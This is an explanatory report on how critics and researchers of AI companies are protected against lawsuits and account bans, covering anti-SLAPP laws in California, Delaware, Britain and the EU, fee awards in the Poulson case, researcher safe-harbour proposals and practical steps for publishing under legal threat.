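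It is harder to show that AI companies copied tobacco's methods of attacking critics. Some of the tactics in the review, such as lawsuits, complaints and public attacks on a critic's credibility, also appear in disputes over AI. But Evans-Reeves and colleagues found many of them in the food industry too, so companies with lawyers and publicists may use them against unwelcome critics without copying tobacco. Evidence of copying would be an internal document that cites tobacco's campaigns, or consultants who worked on campaigns for both industries.

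Cutting off a researcher's access to the product has stopped research on technology platforms, but it isn't among the review's ten tactics because cigarette companies had little use for it. Someone who checks AI companies only for the tobacco industry's methods would therefore miss it.

The Abdallas also said they chose tobacco partly to make use of people's "negative gut reaction" to its funding of universities. The comparison may persuade readers to take conflicts of interest seriously. But the reaction comes largely from the harm cigarettes did to smokers and what the industry hid about it, so readers can't use it to judge whether pressure from an AI company has kept a particular finding from the public.

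## What protects critics, and whether it changes what is published

Vice defeated ShotSpotter's lawsuit but still had to pay its own lawyers. Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to shift that cost to companies that bring weak claims over speech. California's law is among the strongest, but it now gives critics much less protection in federal court than in state court.

### How an anti-SLAPP motion works in California

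The statute, reprinted in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), lets a defendant ask a judge to throw out a claim near the start of a lawsuit.

1. The defendant files a "special motion to strike", normally within 60 days of receiving the complaint. This pauses discovery, so the company can't demand the critic's files in the meantime unless the judge sees good cause for a particular request.
2. The defendant must show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning connected with a public issue.
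3. The company must then show a "probability" of winning. The judge reads the complaint and sworn statements but holds no trial. Despite the wording, California courts ask only for a legally sound claim with enough evidence to support a verdict.
4. If the company fails, the judge strikes the claim and must order the company to pay the defendant's legal fees for the motion. A company that defeats the motion recovers its own fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant solely to cause delay.
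5. Whoever loses the motion can appeal immediately.

Critics of AI products should usually pass the first part of the test. According to *California*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, courts consider whether the speech concerns someone in the public eye, conduct that could affect many people, or a widely debated topic. Criticism of software that police or schools use would normally qualify.

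The company's motive for suing is irrelevant to both parts of the test. This makes the law workable, because motive is hard to prove, but it also allows a company with a reasonable claim to continue its lawsuit even if it mainly wants to silence someone. Ian Linkletter's application under British Columbia's similar law failed largely because Proctorio's claims had some merit.

A recent California case shows what the motion costs. In 2023 the journalist Jack Poulson reported that police had arrested Maury Blackman, a former chief executive of the data company Premise Data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that prosecutors did not pursue charges and that a court had sealed the arrest record before Poulson published. Poulson had also written about Premise Data's military contracts. Blackman sued Poulson, the newsletter platform Substack, Amazon's web-hosting business and Tech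 Inquiry, which carried the post on its website.

Blackman filed the complaint in October 2024, and the judge struck all of it in February 2025. Three of the defendants then asked for their legal fees. The table compares the spending they claimed in a motion published by EFF (2025) with the awards in San Francisco Superior Court's *John Doe vs. Substack, Inc., a Delaware Corporation et al* (2025).

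| Defendant | Fees and costs claimed | Awarded | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulson | $157,426 | $145,362 | 92% |
| Substack | $516,478 | $225,809 | 44% |
| Tech Inquiry | $60,820 | $40,280 | 66% |

The judge refused to make Blackman pay for work on other disputes in the case, such as his request for an emergency order and his attempt to sue anonymously. A plaintiff can therefore run up costs that a critic won't get back even after winning. Substack also recovered less because the judge thought its lawyers had duplicated work and kept unclear records.

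Suppose a motion costs a critic $150,000 and has an 80% chance of success. Without fee shifting, the critic pays all of it. If a winning critic recovers 92% of the cost, the average cost falls to about $40,000, and at 44% it falls to about $97,000. But the critic must first find the $150,000 or a lawyer willing to wait for payment. Noble (2026), one of Poulson's lawyers, announced in *Victory! California Appeals Court Refuses to Revive Surveillance Tech CEO’s Meritless Lawsuit* that an appeals court had upheld the dismissal almost two years after Blackman sued.

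An appeal can also reverse a defendant's win. *Appellant's Reversal Of Entire SLAPP Grant* describes a California case in which two defendants won $573,668 in fees, but the court had to reconsider the award after they lost part of the underlying ruling on appeal.

### What Gopher Media v. Melone removed

A company can often sue a critic from another state in federal court, where California's law is weaker. Gopher Media, a marketing agency, posted on Instagram and Yelp about Andrew Melone and his restaurant, and Melone claimed defamation. A federal judge refused to strike his claims because the posts concerned a private dispute, and Gopher Media appealed.

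On 9 October 2025, eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, unanimously dismissed the appeal in *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (Murguia, 2025). The court overruled a 2003 decision that had let defendants appeal as soon as they lost an anti-SLAPP motion. It reasoned that deciding such a motion involves the merits of the case, and that an appeals court can still review the ruling on it after a final judgment.

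Gopher Media's lawyers, Cobern, Handal and Bogorad, answered in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that a right to avoid a trial is worthless once the trial has happened. They have a point, especially for a small publisher that would settle rather than pay for two more years of litigation. A defendant no longer has a right to appeal early, but can still ask the trial judge for permission.

Federal courts had already weakened the law in other ways. Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*, explain that filing the motion in federal court doesn't automatically pause discovery, that the plaintiff may still rewrite the complaint, and that the ordinary federal tests for dismissal apply. Some of them had filed a brief supporting the right to appeal. Mandatory fees survive for now, but four of the eleven judges wanted to stop applying the law in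 federal court altogether. Two argued for keeping the fees.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 15 June 2026, as Mealey's *U.S. High Court Won’t Review Dismissal Of Appeal In Anti-SLAPP Online Review* (2026) reported. On 5 October it also declined to hear a dispute over Nevada's anti-SLAPP law, according to its docket for *Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al* (2026). Declining to hear a case doesn't endorse the lower court's ruling, so the wider question remains open even though the Ninth Circuit's decision stands.

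In January 2026, the Supreme Court may have made it harder for critics to use state anti-SLAPP laws in federal court. Bloomberg Law's *California Anti-SLAPP Law Takes a Hit in Supreme Court Ruling* (2026) explains that *Berk v. Choy*, a medical malpractice case, strengthened the rule that state laws must give way when they conflict with federal court procedure. Congress could settle the matter with a federal anti-SLAPP law. Freedom of the Press Foundation is campaigning for one in *We need a federal anti-SLAPP law*, and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in 2024.

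The Center for Countering Digital Hate won its anti-SLAPP motion against X in a federal court in California, so it never needed the right to an immediate appeal that Gopher Media lost. A group that lost the same motion today might have to go through discovery and a trial before it could appeal.

### Delaware, Britain and the European Union

On 15 September 2025, Delaware's governor signed a statute replacing the narrow law that had failed to help Vice. Delaware Business Court Insider's *Delaware Has Become Defamation Plaintiffs' Favorite Venue* (2025) explains that the new law pauses discovery, allows an immediate appeal and makes the plaintiff pay the defendant's fees if, for example, the complaint fails to state a valid claim. Judge Rennie dismissed ShotSpotter's complaint for roughly that reason, so Vice could probably have recovered fees under the new law. The law probably doesn't apply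 to lawsuits already under way, and it is uncertain whether federal courts will apply it.

Many large American media companies are incorporated in Delaware, which makes it an easy place to sue them. So the change in Delaware's law could matter more to national newsrooms than a similar law in another small state.

Britain's law is much narrower. A court in England and Wales can strike out a claim as a SLAPP only if the publication relates to economic crime, such as fraud or tax evasion. *A taxing SLAPP* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the first ruling under this law, *Kamal v. Tax Policy Associates*. Setu Kamal, a tax barrister, had sued the campaigner Dan Neidle and his nonprofit for £8 million over an article about a tax scheme.

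To call a claim a SLAPP, the court has to find that:

- the claimant's conduct restrains the defendant's speech, or is meant to
- the information has to do with economic crime
- the defendant published at least partly for a purpose related to the public interest in fighting such crime
- the claimant intended to cause harassment, expense or other harm beyond what properly conducted litigation involves.

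The claimant must also fail to show that the claim is more likely than not to succeed. The court found that Kamal's case met all these conditions. It inferred intent because he had applied for an injunction without telling the defendants, inflated the value of his claim, and tried to get at their sources and subscribers. It stressed that even repeated incompetence isn't enough.

The Kamal case is a weak guide to how the law would work against a technology company. The court had already rejected Kamal's whole claim on ordinary grounds, and he gave no evidence about his intentions. A company with experienced lawyers would follow the procedural rules and give a court far less evidence from which to infer its intentions. A bigger obstacle is that the law applies only to economic crime, so it would not cover an article about a biased hiring tool, though it might cover one accusing an AI company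 of deceiving its investors.

The European Union's anti-SLAPP directive covers public participation generally, but applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put it into national law. Ireland did so about a month before the Kamal ruling. Lewis Silkin considers the Irish act more protective than the British one because it isn't limited to economic crime. One country's statute is poor evidence of how courts across the EU will apply the directive. The directive wouldn't have helped Republik, because Switzerland isn't an EU member.

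### Whether these laws change what companies and journalists do

American states adopted anti-SLAPP laws at different times, so economists can study the laws' effects with the difference-in-differences method described earlier. Most of these studies measure how companies behave. Chen and Li's *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk* comes closest to measuring news coverage.

The study's main result is that companies based in a state became less likely to suffer sudden falls in share price after the state passed a law protecting critics. Such falls can happen when a company has hidden bad news and it all comes out at once. Media coverage also became more negative. This supports the idea that the laws let some bad news come out, but tone is an imperfect measure of that. Reporters might publish the same number of critical stories in harsher language, and more negative coverage isn't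 necessarily more accurate.

Guernsey, Serfling and Yan (2026), in *When Speaking Freely Pays*, also found more unfavourable information from outsiders after the laws passed. Investors then accepted a lower return for holding the companies' shares, presumably because they worried less about hidden problems. The study uses more than 50,000 yearly observations of companies from 1987 to 2023, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When Free Speech Lowers the Cost of Equity* (2025). But the return investors accept depends on many things besides criticism, so it is a very indirect measure of which findings reach the public.

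Companies that expect more scrutiny may also cause less harm. Chen, Ke and Kuang, in *Silencing Pollution*, used data from 1990 to 2019 and found lower toxic emissions after anti-SLAPP laws passed, with no reduction in economic activity. *The Effect of Anti-SLAPP Statutes on Corporate Pollution* reached a similar conclusion from data on individual plants. Bozos, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, found fewer workplace injuries. Their design is the most convincing of the three because it compares workplaces within the same company in states with and without a law, which rules out company-wide changes as an explanation.

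These improvements make the effect on news harder to measure. If a law frees critics to speak and also leads companies to pollute less, there is less pollution to report, so the number of critical articles could stay the same even though the law worked.

The studies also share some weaknesses. A state that passes an anti-SLAPP law may be tightening environmental or labour rules at the same time. And a company doesn't always sue in its home state. ShotSpotter, a California company, sued in Delaware. Schaufele is more sceptical about how much the laws matter, arguing that SLAPPs have narrower economic effects than people often suggest because such a suit typically protects a separate project that criticism might block, often a property development. An AI company waiting for a city council to approve its contract would be in a similar position, but many companies that dislike an article wouldn't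 be.

None of these studies measures reporting on AI. A researcher could start with Delaware's new law, counting critical articles about AI companies before and after September 2025 and comparing outlets that companies can easily sue there with outlets they can't. The comparison would be difficult because AI news has grown rapidly since then and a national publisher may face lawsuits in several states.

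### Safe harbours for people who test AI

Anti-SLAPP laws protect people who are sued over what they say, but not researchers whose accounts a company closes. In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues therefore asked AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers and not to suspend their accounts.

The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue anyone who tests its model in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that X used against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the test, and would not bring copyright claims for bypassing technical locks. The company couldn't be the sole judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw the promise whenever it disliked a result.

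The second, a technical safe harbour, protects the researcher's account. The company would promise to provide a transparent appeal, to restore accounts it had closed by mistake, and not to restrict research on the grounds that the research might harm the company's interests. Universities or nonprofits could also approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as such an intermediary for its social media data.

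In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's private data and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This confidentiality period, like the delays OpenAI can request from its evaluators, is easier to justify for a security flaw than for evidence that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

The promise not to close researchers' accounts matters more in practice than the promise not to sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers losing accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. A company can close an account in minutes without a lawyer, and some researchers lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees. The promise not to sue also doesn't protect researchers from prosecutors or third parties, such as a film studio whose characters a model has copied.

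After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI adopted part of the legal promise by extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though what that covered was still ambiguous. At that time, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, and kept the final say over who had acted in good faith. The agreements OpenAI and Anthropic made with outside evaluators in autumn 2026 cover only the groups each company selected, so they aren't a substitute for the legal promise. Since a developer can rewrite its policy at any time, a researcher should check the current version and save a copy before starting.

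In a follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a system for passing each report to every developer it might affect. This would help with faults that many chatbots share. But the proposal would mainly get reports to developers, so the public would benefit only if researchers remained free to publish.

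### A procedure for publishing under threat

A researcher or editor can reduce the risk further, in roughly this order.

| Step | Main cost | Threat it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Check contracts and terms of service | A few hours of legal advice, and sometimes a narrower test | Contract, copyright and confidentiality claims; account bans |
| Record the method | Staff time throughout the test | Claims that the result is false or unrepeatable |
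| Secure counsel and insurance | Premiums and legal fees | The expense of a lawsuit or subpoena |
| Separate fact from opinion | Editing time and some dramatic wording | Defamation claims and demands for a reply |
| Seek comment | Days or weeks of delay, and advance warning to the company | Claims that the publisher ignored contrary evidence |
| Preserve copies | Little money, but more files for a subpoena to reach | Takedowns, closed accounts and changed products |
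| Correct errors fast | Staff time and embarrassment | Demands to withdraw the whole work |

Checking contracts comes first because a tester usually accepts the terms when opening an account. Former employees need advice before they hand over documents. A critic who reproduces company material should use only as much as is needed to make the point, since a judge held it against Linkletter that he had shared more than he needed to. Testing a downloadable model avoids the risk of a ban, but not every legal risk. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the model's output became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

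A good record includes every prompt and answer, the date, the model version and the settings. It should also include tests that found nothing wrong, since a university panel faulted Susan Schiffman for omitting negative results. If a colleague at another institution repeats the test from a separate account, the finding is stronger and the work can continue even if one account is banned.

Counsel and insurance are the most expensive step, and the hardest to arrange late. Insurers turned down The Midas Project after OpenAI subpoenaed it, so a small group is better off applying before it publishes anything contentious. The cost can exceed even Poulson's. *SLAPP Merits Appeal Did Not Stay Any Fee Proceeding* describes another California case, in which Netflix won $251,870 in fees after defeating a defamation suit. Groups such as EFF represent some critics for free.

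One letter from a lawyer is sometimes enough to end a legal threat. Reuters had described Appin, an Indian company, as hackers for hire. Appin persuaded an Indian court to order the article taken down, then demanded that other sites remove their coverage. By its own account, Techdirt refused with EFF's help and never heard from the company again. The legal site Lawfare redacted its article. Reuters later got the order overturned and restored its story, but Lawfare's article was still redacted in September 2026.

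Critics can separate fact from opinion without weakening a finding. They can state as fact, supported by test records, that "the program flagged 40 of the 100 harmless essays we gave it", then add their opinion that "schools shouldn't buy it". Neidle won partly because his article made clear which court judgments and tax records his opinions were based on.

When asking for comment, the writer should put each specific accusation to the company and request the record that could disprove it. If Vice had obtained and read ShotSpotter's full alert, it could have avoided its mistake about the coordinates. The tester should finish and save the work before the writer contacts the company, because the company may fix the fault or close the account once it knows about the test.

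Copies should include the evidence as well as the article, and another organisation should hold at least one. After Joshua Michael's map of Flock's devices went offline, the public could still use the archived version and the raw data. But a subpoena for stored interviews can expose confidential sources, so a group should decide before any dispute begins how long it will keep names. Deleting relevant files once a lawsuit is likely can bring penalties.

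When editors publish a correction, they should specify the exact claim they are withdrawing and which findings still stand. The Associated Press did this when it clarified its ShotSpotter story. Editors should also publish the full wording next to the original story, because other newspapers may not print all of it, as happened with ABC's apology to Philip Morris.
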